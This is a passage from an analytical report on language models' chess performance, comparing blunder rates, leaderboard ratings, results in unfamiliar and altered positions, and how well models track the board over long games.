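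Blunders are also harder to identify in these games. The cards can make a sensible poker bet lose or a foolish one win. A Werewolf player can reason well and still lose because teammates vote the wrong way. Researchers would have to judge each decision by what the player knew at the time, not by how the game ended.

### When a player can undo a mistake

These games differ in what a bad decision costs and how much a player can do about it afterwards.

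| Game | Cost of one bad decision | Chance to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Possibly the whole game | Only if the opponent also makes a mistake |
| Vending business | Usually some sales or the price of an order | Check the stock, reorder or change supplier |
| Pokémon | Usually time and some money | Try again with the same team |
| Poker | A few chips or all of them | Win chips back, if any are left |
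| Werewolf | A wrong vote or a player's credibility | Persuade the others in a later round |

Brittleness in chess means occasionally making a terrible move, while in managing a business it means being unable to recover from an ordinary mistake. The two weaknesses may go together, but a model can have one without the other.

Suppose a model makes a serious error on 2% of its steps, both in chess and in a simulated business. Under the constant-error baseline, it has about a 45% chance of playing 40 chess moves without a blunder. In a business run of 3,000 messages, it would make about 60 serious errors. If it recovers from 99% of them and abandons the business after the rest, it has a 0.02% chance of giving up at each message and a 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%, chance of finishing the run. If it recovers from only 95%, its chance of finishing falls to about 5%. A small change in the recovery rate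 can therefore greatly change the chance of finishing a long run, even if the error rate stays the same. This may partly explain why newer models survive a simulated year while still misremembering prices and repeating failed requests.

Scores from different games are also hard to compare. A chess result depends heavily on the worst move, while the time taken to finish Pokémon includes every detour. A simulated business's bank balance depends on bargaining as well as reliability, so Fable 5.2 could rank below a model that made more mistakes but got better prices. Even the two versions of Vending-Bench aren't directly comparable, because the second runs for longer, has tougher suppliers, provides better tools and counts only cash.

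The harness can change which mistakes are recoverable. A reminder to check the storage in the afternoon might have saved Sonnet's business, but a summary recording that the business had closed could have made the error harder to undo.

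## Error rates over many chess games

Individual games can show that a model can make a terrible move, but not how often it does. To measure that rate, researchers have to keep every game and grade every move. Most public leaderboards publish only ratings, which depend on wins, draws and losses. The most detailed blunder counts come from 2025 models, and models have become much stronger since then.

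### How well models play in late 2026

The best models now play about as well as strong club players. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the chessbenchllm leaderboard, estimates the models' strength on the scale Lichess uses for slow games. The ratings are based partly on games against engines with established Lichess ratings, and a player that moves at random is set at 400, the lowest rating on Lichess.

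| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
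| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258–498 | 38 | 97.2% |

Fifteen combinations of model and setting rank above Maia-1900, a program that imitates players rated about 1900. Many of these ratings are based on few games, and one is based on a single loss. For its 2025 ranking, Google's Game Arena ran over 40 matches between each pair of models, according to Chessdom.

Progress has been erratic. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the 2023 model that made an unsound rook sacrifice against Carlini's coworker, still ranks above o3. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at its high reasoning setting but only 623 at medium, so the setting can matter more than the choice of model.

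Other leaderboards give very different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads ChessBench with a rating of just 1149, according to *ChessBench* (2026), a secondhand summary written by Claude in July. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that in April it was rated 1869 on a third leaderboard. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns that Elo ratings from different pools of players aren't comparable. But different scales can't explain why GPT-5.5 comes second on ChessBench and plays no better than a random mover on chessbenchllm, so the harness or the reasoning setting probably matters too.

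According to Claude's summary, illegal moves cause the low ChessBench ratings. ChessBench tracks illegal moves with a coherence score, the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the best coherence, 0.915, but only the fourth-highest rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rating with a coherence of 0.810, so illegal moves can't fully explain which models win.

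Illegal moves probably explain even less about the losses on chessbenchllm. GPT-6 Astra lost 28 of its 61 games at the high setting. A model forfeits if it makes two illegal attempts at the same move, but only about one in 200 of Astra's first attempts was illegal. If its games averaged 40 moves, it made about 12 illegal first attempts, so at least 16 of its losses must have had another cause. The ratings don't show whether those were sudden blunders or slow defeats.

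### Blunder counts in LLM Chess

Kolasani and colleagues counted blunders. They tested more than 50 models, each in 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could take the three actions described earlier but were not shown previous moves. A game ended in a draw if it reached 100 moves.

Among the 44 models that won or drew at least once, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, while other models won 0.7%. Failures to follow the harness's instructions ended an average of 24.4% of the reasoning models' games and 71.9% of the others'. Another 35 models lost every game through such failures, so the results for all the models tested were worse than these averages.

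Most of the failures had little to do with chess. For every 1,000 moves, the 76 models gave about 123 replies that the harness couldn't interpret and made 75 illegal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% on its own. When Kolasani and colleagues had it and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini propose actions for GPT-4.1 to choose from, the score rose to 79% and every game reached a normal end. GPT-4.1 alone scored only 44%, so Gemini had apparently been finding good moves but failing to submit them properly.

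Kolasani and colleagues also reported, for three models, how often a move fell into each error category and how often it matched the engine's first choice.

| Type of move | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini (low) | o4-mini (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | 31.3% | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistake | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Inaccuracy | 13.4% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Engine's first choice | 4.1% | 10.8% | 19.5% |

All three models made more blunders than mistakes, although a blunder is the larger error. The random opponent may explain this, since a random player often leaves pieces where they can be taken for nothing, so the result isn't clear evidence that models tend to fail badly when they fail at all. Suppose the game is level and White, the random player, leaves a queen where the model, playing Black, can take it for nothing. The engine now rates Black about 900 centipawns ahead, which gives a Win% of 96.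 If the model overlooks the capture, its Win% drops back to about 50 and the move counts as a blunder, even though Black is no worse off than before White's error.

The same oversight can also count as several blunders. If a model leaves its queen under attack, a competent opponent takes it at once, but a random one usually plays something else. If the model then fails to save the queen on its next turn, that counts as another blunder. We therefore can't infer from these rates how often the same models would blunder against a good player.

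In a larger set of 159 games against an opponent that moved at random, o4-mini at its medium setting drew 12% by stalemate, which happens when the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. The model was probably far ahead in most of these draws and lost the win through a single careless move.

### What the model sees

The way the harness described the board also mattered. When it used FEN instead of drawing the board with chess symbols, o4-mini's score at the low setting rose from 73% to 95%, while Grok 3 Mini's hardly changed. o4-mini had seemed to do better without a list of legal moves because the version of the harness without the list used FEN. When both versions used FEN, removing the list lowered its score from 95% to 87%.

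Showing the models the earlier moves reduced o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6% and Grok 3 Mini's from 9.1% to 3.5%, but o4-mini's score rose only from 73% to 77%. The opponent moves at random and rarely punishes a blunder, so avoiding blunders gains little. To win, the model still has to force checkmate within 100 moves. In a larger set of 74 games under the standard harness, o4-mini reached the move limit in 28% and drew by stalemate in 18%.

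This result is also some evidence against self-conditioning in chess, because o4-mini blundered less when it could see its earlier errors in the move list. But the list contained only moves, and a conversation full of confused comments and failed attempts might affect a model differently.

### Results against a graded engine

Kolasani and colleagues then tested the stronger models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest level plays at about 250 on the Chess.com scale, and each further level adds 125 points. They estimated a model's rating from the standard Elo formula for a player's expected score:

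Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

At its low setting, o3 had a rating of 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com player. The models always played Black, so the 758 includes 35 points to make up for moving second. Without them, o3's rating is 723, and the formula gives the predictions below. o3 played 32 or 33 games at each level.

| Engine's rating | Predicted score for o3 | Actual score |
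|---|---|---|
| 250 | 94% | 82% |
| 375 | 88% | 73% |
| 500 | 78% | 76% |
| 625 | 64% | 68% |
| 750 | 46% | 72% |
| 1375 | 2% | 3% |

o3 did worse than predicted against the weakest opponents and much better against the engine rated 750. A player who threw away about a fifth of its games, whoever the opponent was, could produce this pattern. It would lose some games that it should win easily, which would lower its rating and make its results against stronger opponents look surprisingly good.

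But the engine's lower levels may be closer in strength than their ratings imply. Grok 3 Mini's results also fell less than the formula predicts, from 52% to 25% between the first and fifth levels rather than from about 73% to 13%. Playing the engine's levels against one another would help show whether this is the case.

### What a blunder rate of 4.2% predicts

Under the constant-error baseline, a player who blunders on 4.2% of moves has a 1 − 0.958⁴⁰, or about 82%, chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves, and would average 1.7 blunders over those moves. The same player would have a 28% chance of playing 30 moves in a row without a blunder, so long stretches of competent play would be common.

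The 82% figure assumes that the risk is the same in every game. If the player instead blunders on 1% of moves in nine games out of ten and on 33% in the tenth, the average is still 4.2%, but only about 40% of 40-move games contain a blunder, because most of the blunders occur in a few games.

Researchers would need the number of blunders in each game to distinguish these players. With a constant blunder rate, the number of blunders in a 40-move game has a variance of about 1.6, close to its average of 1.7. For the player with occasional terrible games, the variance is about 16. A high variance would be evidence that play is more uneven than the baseline predicts, though it could also arise because some opponents create harder positions.

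Blunders could also cluster within a game. One test is to compare the risk just after a blunder with the risk at other times, but this can understate or overstate the clustering. A player whose Win% has fallen below 30 can't blunder again until it recovers, which makes blunders look less clustered. A complicated position that lasts several moves can make them look more clustered. So can an opponent that moves at random, because it may not take a hanging queen, and the player can then blunder again by leaving the queen there.

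A blunder rate that rises with the move number would also depart from the baseline, provided the later positions are no harder. Kolasani and colleagues report one rate for the whole game, so we can't tell from their figures whether the rate rises during a game.

### Forfeits and the phase of the game

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides some data on illegal moves, rather than blunders, by phase of the game. It had 13 models play one another, a random player and Maia-1100, a version of Maia that imitates weaker players. In most games the harness gave the models a list of legal moves. It allowed five retries after a failed attempt, and a model that still produced no legal move lost the game.

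Forfeits ended about 380 of the 1,218 games in Liu and colleagues' breakdown of results, or 55% of the games that had a winner. The abstract mentions more than 800 games. The paper describes 31.1% of the decisive games as forfeits and 25.2% as checkmates, but these figures are shares of all games. Forfeit and checkmate were the only ways to win, so shares of the decisive games would add up to 100%. The two figures add up to 56.3%, which matches the share of all games that had a winner.

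The figures for individual players are less reliable. They add up to 353 wins by forfeit but only 184 losses by forfeit, though each such win should have a matching loss.

As in LLM Chess, failed attempts often had causes unrelated to the position on the board. When o3 played without a list of legal moves, 51% of its attempts were in the wrong format and only 1.6% were illegal moves. Maia-1100 won all 44 of its games in ChessArena, but that result is out of date because the best models of 2026 are rated well above Maia-1100's 1628 on chessbenchllm.

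Illegal moves became rarer as games went on, falling from 5.4% of attempts in the first 40 moves to 3.2% in the next 40 and 1.9% in the 40 after that. If models gradually lost track of the game, one would expect the rate to rise.

The decline has at least two other explanations. First, weak models drop out early. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, the lowest-ranked model, lost 31 games after an average of four moves, so it contributed almost nothing to the later figures. Second, late positions are simpler. With 24 or more pieces on the board, 5.5% of attempts were illegal, compared with 1.6% when fewer than 12 remained.

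The harness showed most models the current board, which may also have hidden a decline in play. In a separate test, models had to work out the position from the conversation alone, without a list of legal moves. DeepSeek-R1's illegal moves came after an average of 112 turns of conversation, compared with 72 for its legal moves. Non-reasoning models showed no clear pattern of this kind.

Neither set of figures shows whether legal blunders become more common, because a model could make only legal moves in an endgame and still play it badly.

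### Hard positions and human blunders

People also blunder unevenly. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied how well a player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position predict a blunder. They used positions with so few pieces that computers have solved them, so they could identify blunders without estimating Win%. In these positions, a blunder is a move that worsens the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw.

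One measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 18 of 20 legal moves throw away the win, a player moving at random will blunder 90% of the time, compared with 10% if only 2 do. Difficulty predicted human blunders much better than skill or time did. In some positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones.

A good player who suddenly blunders may therefore have reached a dangerous position rather than become less reliable. But this measure of difficulty can mislead too. If a player's queen is under attack, most legal moves may lose it, yet any beginner can see that the queen has to move.

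In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,008 Lichess puzzles, whose ratings reflect how hard they are for people. This allows a rough comparison between what models and people find hard. When given a list of legal moves, o3 solved 98% of the puzzles rated 200–600, 63% of those rated 1400–1800 and 1% of those rated 2600–3000. Because its failure rate ranged from 2% to 99%, a single error rate can't describe its performance. Differences in solution length may explain some of this range, because a solver had to find every move.

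Maia-1100, the stand-in for human players, solved 99%, 83% and 28% of the puzzles in the same three groups. It was about as good as o3 at the easiest puzzles but much better at the hardest. So o3 mostly failed on puzzles that people also find hard, and those errors need no special explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example of unexpected weakness. It solved only 37% of the easiest puzzles, although it ranked close to o3 on ChessArena's main leaderboard.

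A model that solves a chess puzzle might still miss the same idea during a game. The solver of a puzzle knows it contains a tactic, but nobody tells a player in a game when to look carefully.

### What average centipawn loss hides

Many chess sites summarize a player's accuracy as average centipawn loss, the average gap between the engine's evaluation of the best move and its evaluation of the move the player chose. This average can hide occasional blunders in otherwise good play.

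Two players can have the same average centipawn loss even if only one of them blunders. Suppose one player loses 30 centipawns on each of 40 moves, while another loses only 8 on each of 39 moves but 888 on the remaining one. Both average 30. From a level position, losing 30 centipawns lowers Win% by less than 3 points, while losing 888 lowers it by about 46.

The average also depends on how the software scores checkmate. LLM Chess counts any forced mate as 1,000 centipawns, so a blunder that turns a level position into a forced loss adds 25 centipawns to a player's average over 40 moves. If the software scored mate as 10,000, the same blunder would add 250. Win% depends much less on this choice, because the blunder lowers it by between 47 and 50 points either way.

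Large losses in won positions also distort the average. In one ChessArena game, DeepSeek-R1 played an ordinary move when it could have given checkmate. If it was still far ahead afterward, the oversight might greatly raise its average loss while barely affecting its chance of winning.

A blunder rate is more informative. Chess Arena, a site where anyone can enter a model, lists blunders per 100 moves alongside average centipawn loss. (The site is unrelated to the study with a similar name.) But a blunder rate is also an average, so a player who blunders on 4.2% of moves in every game can have the same rate as one who plays nine nearly clean games and then blunders repeatedly in the tenth.

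## Tests with unfamiliar and altered chess positions

Carlsen guessed that Grok had learned only opening theory. Books, forums and databases cover the common openings in detail, so a model can play them largely from memory. Most later positions are new, so the model has to work out what to do. If models blunder because they can no longer rely on memory, their moves should get worse as positions become less familiar, even when the positions are no harder.

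Chess games quickly diverge from recorded games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on 16 million Lichess games and checked 100 games it played. After ten moves by each side, none matched a game in the training data. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) simulated 50 games of strong play and looked up every position in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. The share of positions found in the database fell rapidly and was lowest around move 30.

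Recall could therefore explain why a model makes more errors after about the first ten moves. It doesn't explain why a model plays well until move 30 and then blunders on move 31, because the positions on those two moves are about equally new. Bad luck or some other cause would have to explain that blunder.

### Sorting positions by familiarity

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Pleiss and colleagues had to estimate how familiar a position would be. They made three groups of 500 positions:

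- **WD (within-distribution):** opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the database.
- **ND (near-distribution):** positions reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side, and absent from the database.
- **OOD (out-of-distribution):** boards with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position in FEN and was asked for the best move. Stockfish then measured how many centipawns the move lost, up to 1,000. Illegal moves and moves that allowed checkmate both counted as 1,000.

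For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss was 4.75 times higher in ND positions than in WD positions, and 7.79 times higher in OOD positions. These figures seem to be averages of three very different ratios. From WD to OOD positions, the loss rose by a factor of about 1.7 for GPT-3.5, 5 for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-5. GPT-3.5 has the smallest ratio because it also did badly in the openings.

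The table shows how much illegal moves contributed. Each cell lists results for WD, ND and OOD positions, in that order. The figures come from a second analysis, which used the moves the models wrote in the style of "e2e4", so they differ slightly from those behind the ratios above.

| Model | Illegal moves | Average loss, illegal moves counted as 1,000 | Average loss, legal moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
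| GPT-3.5 | 63%, 82%, 96% | 648, 893, 989 | 54, 394, 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14%, 28%, 68% | 175, 514, 849 | 36, 325, 535 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 3%, 21%, 65% | 56, 441, 838 | 26, 292, 537 |
| GPT-5 (moderate reasoning) | 0%, 0%, 12% | 9, 70, 287 | 9, 70, 186 |

The penalty for illegal moves lowers the ratios. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in only 3% of WD positions, yet they account for 30 of the 56 centipawns it lost on average. When only legal moves are averaged, its loss halves in WD positions but falls by only about a third in OOD positions, so the ratio between the two rises from 15 to 20. The penalty still greatly increases the OOD loss, since 650 of the 838 centipawns come from illegal moves.

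Careless moves also lose more in strange positions, whoever makes them. GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random legal moves in WD positions, but were no better than random in OOD positions. GPT-5's loss rose twentyfold between the two, so the random player's loss rose about fivefold at most. The comparison is rough because GPT-5's average covers only the positions where it found a legal move, while the random player's covers all of them.

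### What more reasoning changed

Moderate reasoning improved GPT-5's play in every group. In ND positions, it eliminated illegal moves and reduced the average loss from 441 to 70 centipawns.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. With more reasoning, the ratio of GPT-5's losses in OOD positions to those in WD positions rose from about 16 to 25. The model used an average of about 17,000 tokens per OOD position and 3,400 per WD position, and each token brought less improvement in the OOD positions.

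The lower return per token in unfamiliar positions is weak evidence that reasoning mostly helps models use what they remember. If that were so, reasoning should help most in the openings, but the proportional improvement was largest in ND positions, at 85%, compared with 77% in WD positions and 65% in OOD positions. Hard positions also take longer to work out, so the lower return may reflect difficulty instead of unfamiliarity.

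In March 2026, Pleiss and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini made illegal moves in 0.2% of WD positions, 8.2% of ND positions and 51.6% of OOD positions. Claude's figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. However, 200 of Claude's 500 OOD answers hit the 1,024-token limit because it reasoned in prose when the prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format. Of the other 300 answers, 54.3% were illegal moves.

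The newer models therefore still had trouble with strange positions when they answered almost immediately. But GPT-5's improvement suggests that models have much less trouble when they reason before each move.

### Unfamiliar positions are also harder

The three groups differ in more than familiarity. Because pieces were placed randomly in the OOD positions, the player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of WD positions. A player in check must end the threat to the king, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal.

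In one out-of-distribution position, White was in check and had a pawn about to promote. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ignored the check and made an illegal knight move. With moderate reasoning, it identified the check and captured a piece with the knight, but this let Black stop the pawn. The capture lost 992 centipawns and lowered White's Win% from about 77 to 8 by the Lichess formula, so it was a blunder.

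Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules can be harder to apply in some positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the OOD positions where it was in check and only 0.9% of the others. Check can't explain everything, though, because GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves in positions without check still rose from 32.7% in ND positions to 51.7% in OOD positions.

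Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate familiarity from difficulty, and they argue that a position can't be truly unfamiliar if it has the same structure as a familiar one. Chess960 comes closer to a fair comparison than they suggest. Players of this variant shuffle the pieces behind the pawns before the game, which gives 960 starting positions. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that Stockfish gives White an average advantage of 0.33 pawns across these positions, compared with 0.28 in the usual one. Equally balanced positions can still differ in difficulty, but the Chess960 starting positions at least have the same pieces and pawns as the usual one.

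Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used a starting position of this kind, with the knights and bishops swapped. They asked GPT-4 and three other models whether short sequences of opening moves were legal. They also asked where the knights and bishops started, to check that the models had understood the change. Chess was one of 11 tasks they altered in similar ways, such as by setting arithmetic problems in base 9. The models usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did substantially worse than on the standard versions. These results support the recall explanation, but they are from 2023, and the chess task tested knowledge of the rules rather than choice of moves.

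Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a specialized model on about 528 million standard positions, each labeled with Stockfish's choice of move, and then had it play whole games of Chess960. It made legal moves 99.36% of the time, almost as often as in standard chess (99.92%). Its play weakened more. Against five weaker versions of Stockfish, it finished third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960.

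Mészáros and colleagues also tested boards with as many as 15 white knights. The model's moves were legal in 90.2% of these positions but matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2.0%. A model can evidently follow the rules on very strange boards while rarely finding the best move. This model was trained only on chess, so the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots.

Tang (2026) argues in *Generalization or Memorization?* that whether a chess model can make legal moves depends largely on the kinds of position in its training data. On checkmate puzzles, a small model trained on other puzzles made legal moves 98.5% of the time, while one trained on positions from engine games did so 28.3% of the time. But the first model was trained on 13.3 million positions and the second on fewer than 55,000, so the second may have had too little training.

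### The same position in another form

Another way to hold difficulty constant is to change how a position looks without changing its value. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate pairs of positions in centipawns from White's point of view.

In one pair, Black was to move and Stockfish rated the position at −447, a large advantage for Black. Hu and colleagues then flipped the board from top to bottom, swapped the colors of all the pieces and made it White's turn. A black knight on g7 became a white knight on g2, for example. White now had everything that Black had before, so the score should have kept its size and changed its sign. Stockfish gave +425, nearly the opposite of its first score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 both times, which was close to Stockfish's score for the first position but rated the winning side as losing in the second. DeepSeek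 Chat gave −150 and +150, which was consistent but understated the advantage.

Some of the other transformations preserve a position's value only under certain conditions. A left–right mirror image moves kings from the e-file to the d-file, where they can't castle, so it is equivalent only if castling was already impossible. Rotating the board 180 degrees fails if there are any pawns, because it would, for example, move a white pawn from e2 to d7, one step from becoming a queen. Hu and colleagues therefore removed all pawns before rotating positions. They left castling rights in some of the original positions but kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other.

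| Change | Does it preserve the value? | Pairs scored within 300 centipawns, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Swap colors | Yes, with the sign reversed | 32.2%–77.4% |
| Mirror left to right | Only if neither side can castle | 27.2%–76.0% |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | Only without pawns or castling | 1.6%–10.6% |
| Describe in words instead of FEN | Yes | 54.2%–97.4% |

Leaving rotation aside, the share of pairs whose scores differed by more than 300 centipawns ranged from 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 40.9% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These figures leave out pairs with a refusal, a failed call or a claim of forced checkmate. If we count every pair, DeepSeek Chat was the most consistent, with 82% of pairs within 300 centipawns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least, with 40%.

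These inconsistencies don't show that the models relied on recall. Most of the color-swap positions came from random moves, so the originals were probably as unfamiliar as the altered versions. Some of the differences may also be noise, because each model evaluated each position only once.

Rotation is a better test of familiarity because it usually puts White's king on the far side of the board, where it rarely stands in real games. The models refused to evaluate 355 original positions but 1,367 rotated ones. In 818 of those refusals, the output incorrectly stated that one side had more than one king. Misreading the board is a different problem from having no remembered plan for it, although unfamiliarity might cause both.

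### Judging a position and choosing a move

A model could evaluate positions inaccurately and still choose good moves, because choosing a move depends on comparing the positions that the available moves lead to. If it overrated every position by 300 centipawns, it would still rank the moves correctly.

Hu and colleagues came closer to testing this with pairs of positions one move apart. GPT-5.1 did best, but the size of the change in its evaluation still differed from Stockfish's by an average of 298 centipawns. An error that large could make a losing move look acceptable. But models don't necessarily choose moves by scoring the positions that follow, so we can't infer from this result how often they would blunder.

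A 300-centipawn error also matters far less when one side is already winning easily than in a level position. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, so these results may not apply to how reasoning models judge positions during a game.

### Unfamiliar positions may suggest weak players

A model may also play worse in a strange position because it is imitating weak players. Carlini suggested this in 2023 after finding that a model solved half as many puzzles when the earlier moves were absurd.

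Karvonen tested the idea by changing the small model's internal calculations. He compared the model's activity while it processed games by strong and weak players, then added the difference while the model was playing, to push it towards the moves of stronger players. This raised its win rate against a weak version of Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3% in games that started from the normal position, and from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started after 20 random moves.

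About half of the drop therefore disappeared without any new chess training. The model could play unfamiliar positions better than it usually did, so poor results on them don't always show a lack of ability. The same may be true of large models, but they also learn to answer questions helpfully, which might make them less likely to imitate bad play. Pleiss and colleagues asked for the best move and showed no earlier moves, although a bizarre position alone could suggest that the players were weak.

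### How people cope with strange positions

People probably play worse in unfamiliar positions too. Studies of chess memory by Adriaan de Groot, and later by William Chase and Herbert Simon, suggest that strong players rely on recognizing familiar groups of pieces. Placing pieces at random breaks up most of these groups. The studies tested memory rather than choice of moves, so we can't use them to estimate how much worse people would play.

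On Lichess, where Mészáros and colleagues' model played both people and programs, its rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess, even though it did worse in Chess960 than in standard chess against Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so both sides played worse when the pieces were shuffled. But they couldn't control who played the model, so differences between its opponents may explain the result.

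Pleiss and colleagues expect people to slow down in strange positions but still obey the rules. They cite an experiment in which both experts and novices erred less than 1% of the time when looking for checks, even with unfamiliar symbols for the pieces. But unfamiliar symbols are not the same as an unfamiliar position, and finding a check is easier than choosing a good move. Giving people the same 1,500 positions would be a much better test.

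### Unfamiliarity in whole games

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each play 40 complete games against every other model. On average, the models were about level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middlegame.

The recall explanation predicts this, but it would also happen if each model's error rate stayed constant throughout the game. The weaker models would make more errors from the start, and the effects would add up.

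Illegal moves are more informative because they don't accumulate in this way. In Game Arena, weaker models often needed more than five retries per game, and in games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. But in ChessArena, illegal moves became rarer as games went on. The harnesses may explain the difference, since ChessArena usually listed the legal moves and Game Arena never did.

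Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think memorized openings partly explain the late errors. But they also found that models often failed to deal with a check, and checks are less common in the opening. The best models rarely made illegal moves at any stage. The top Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, so it could nearly always find a legal move in positions it had probably never seen.

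Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues got similar results in a second set of games, which started from 20 different openings. But these openings were popular and only one move per side long, so the positions were still familiar to the models. Starting from Chess960 positions would have been a stronger test of whether the models' good opening play depends on recall.

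## Whether models keep track of the board

A player who judges every position well will still blunder if they picture the wrong one. Language models may fail in this way, choosing a move that would have been sensible in an earlier position. That would explain why some of their blunders look absurd, since the move would be fine if a single piece stood somewhere else.

Suppose a language model is playing Black in a game that begins 1.d4 Nf6 2.Bg5 d5 3.Bxf6. White's bishop has just captured a knight, and Black should take the bishop with a pawn. If the model misses the capture, it will choose a move as though the knight were still on f6 and the bishop still on g5. In that position, reasonable moves would include ...Ne4, which attacks the bishop, and ...e6, which makes way for one of Black's bishops.

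On the real board, 3...Ne4 is illegal because the knight is gone. 3...e6 is legal, but it opens the diagonal between White's bishop and Black's queen, and White replies 4.Bxd8. Black's king can take the bishop, but Black is then behind by the equivalent of nine pawns. Based on material alone, Black's Win% falls from 50 to about 4, so 3...e6 is a blunder. A harness that rejects illegal moves would let the model try again after 3...Ne4, but not after 3...e6.

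### Why long games are harder to track

A list of moves doesn't state where the pieces are, so a model has to work through all the earlier moves to find the position at move 30. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) lists the parts of a complete record: the 64 squares, whose turn it is, which side may still castle, whether a special pawn capture called en passant is available, and two move counters. Two boards can look identical but allow different moves, because a king that has moved and come back can no longer castle.

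Suppose a player updates a mental board one ply at a time, gets each update right 99.9% of the time and never notices an error. The probability that the board is still correct is 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%, after 40 moves (80 plies) and about 85% after 80 moves. The risk of playing from a wrong board therefore rises during the game, whereas under the constant-error baseline the risk is the same on every move.

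Language models don't necessarily work this way. Most are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps of calculation the model can do before it produces a token, and this limit doesn't increase as the game gets longer.

This limit matters for problems like a shell game with five cups, where an observer has to combine all the swaps in the right order to say where each cup ends up. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking chess moves written in the style of "e2e4" contains this problem in the worst case. If two classes of problems called TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve it at every length. Circuits of constant depth can solve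 the problems in TC⁰, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length (*M²RNN*, 2026). In April 2026, *Olmo Hybrid* still described the difference between the two classes as a conjecture.

The theorem has little bearing on games of normal length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that a transformer can track state if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In principle, it can combine moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Combining 80 plies takes seven rounds, and 160 plies take eight. A model of fixed size must fail at some length, but the theory gives no reason to expect a model with dozens of layers to fail at move 30.

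Writing out intermediate steps removes the fixed limit. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues argued this formally in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). If a model writes out the board after every move, it can start the next update from the latest board instead of the whole game. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as carrying results from the last layers back to the first. But the written board has to be right, because a piece missing from one copy will probably be missing from the next.

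Models can also take shortcuts. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, they often search the context instead of tracking state. In the example above, a model could find out what stands on f6 by looking for the last move that ended there, "g5f6", and then for the move that brought a piece to g5, "c1g5". Since a bishop starts on c1, the piece is a bishop. The search takes one step for each move the piece has made, so it should be easier for a bishop that has moved twice than for a queen that has moved nine times. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, found that transformers could track the board with enough training data, but needed access to the whole game to do it well.

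Walker and Lyons compared a small transformer with three recurrent models, which keep a running record and update it after each move. All learned from 10 million Lichess games to report the full position after every ply. The recurrent models did much better at the two smallest sizes, one and two layers. On human games, most of the improvement from making the models larger came by four layers. These results fit the theory, but they also suggest that a transformer needs only modest depth to track ordinary games.

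### Small models that build a board

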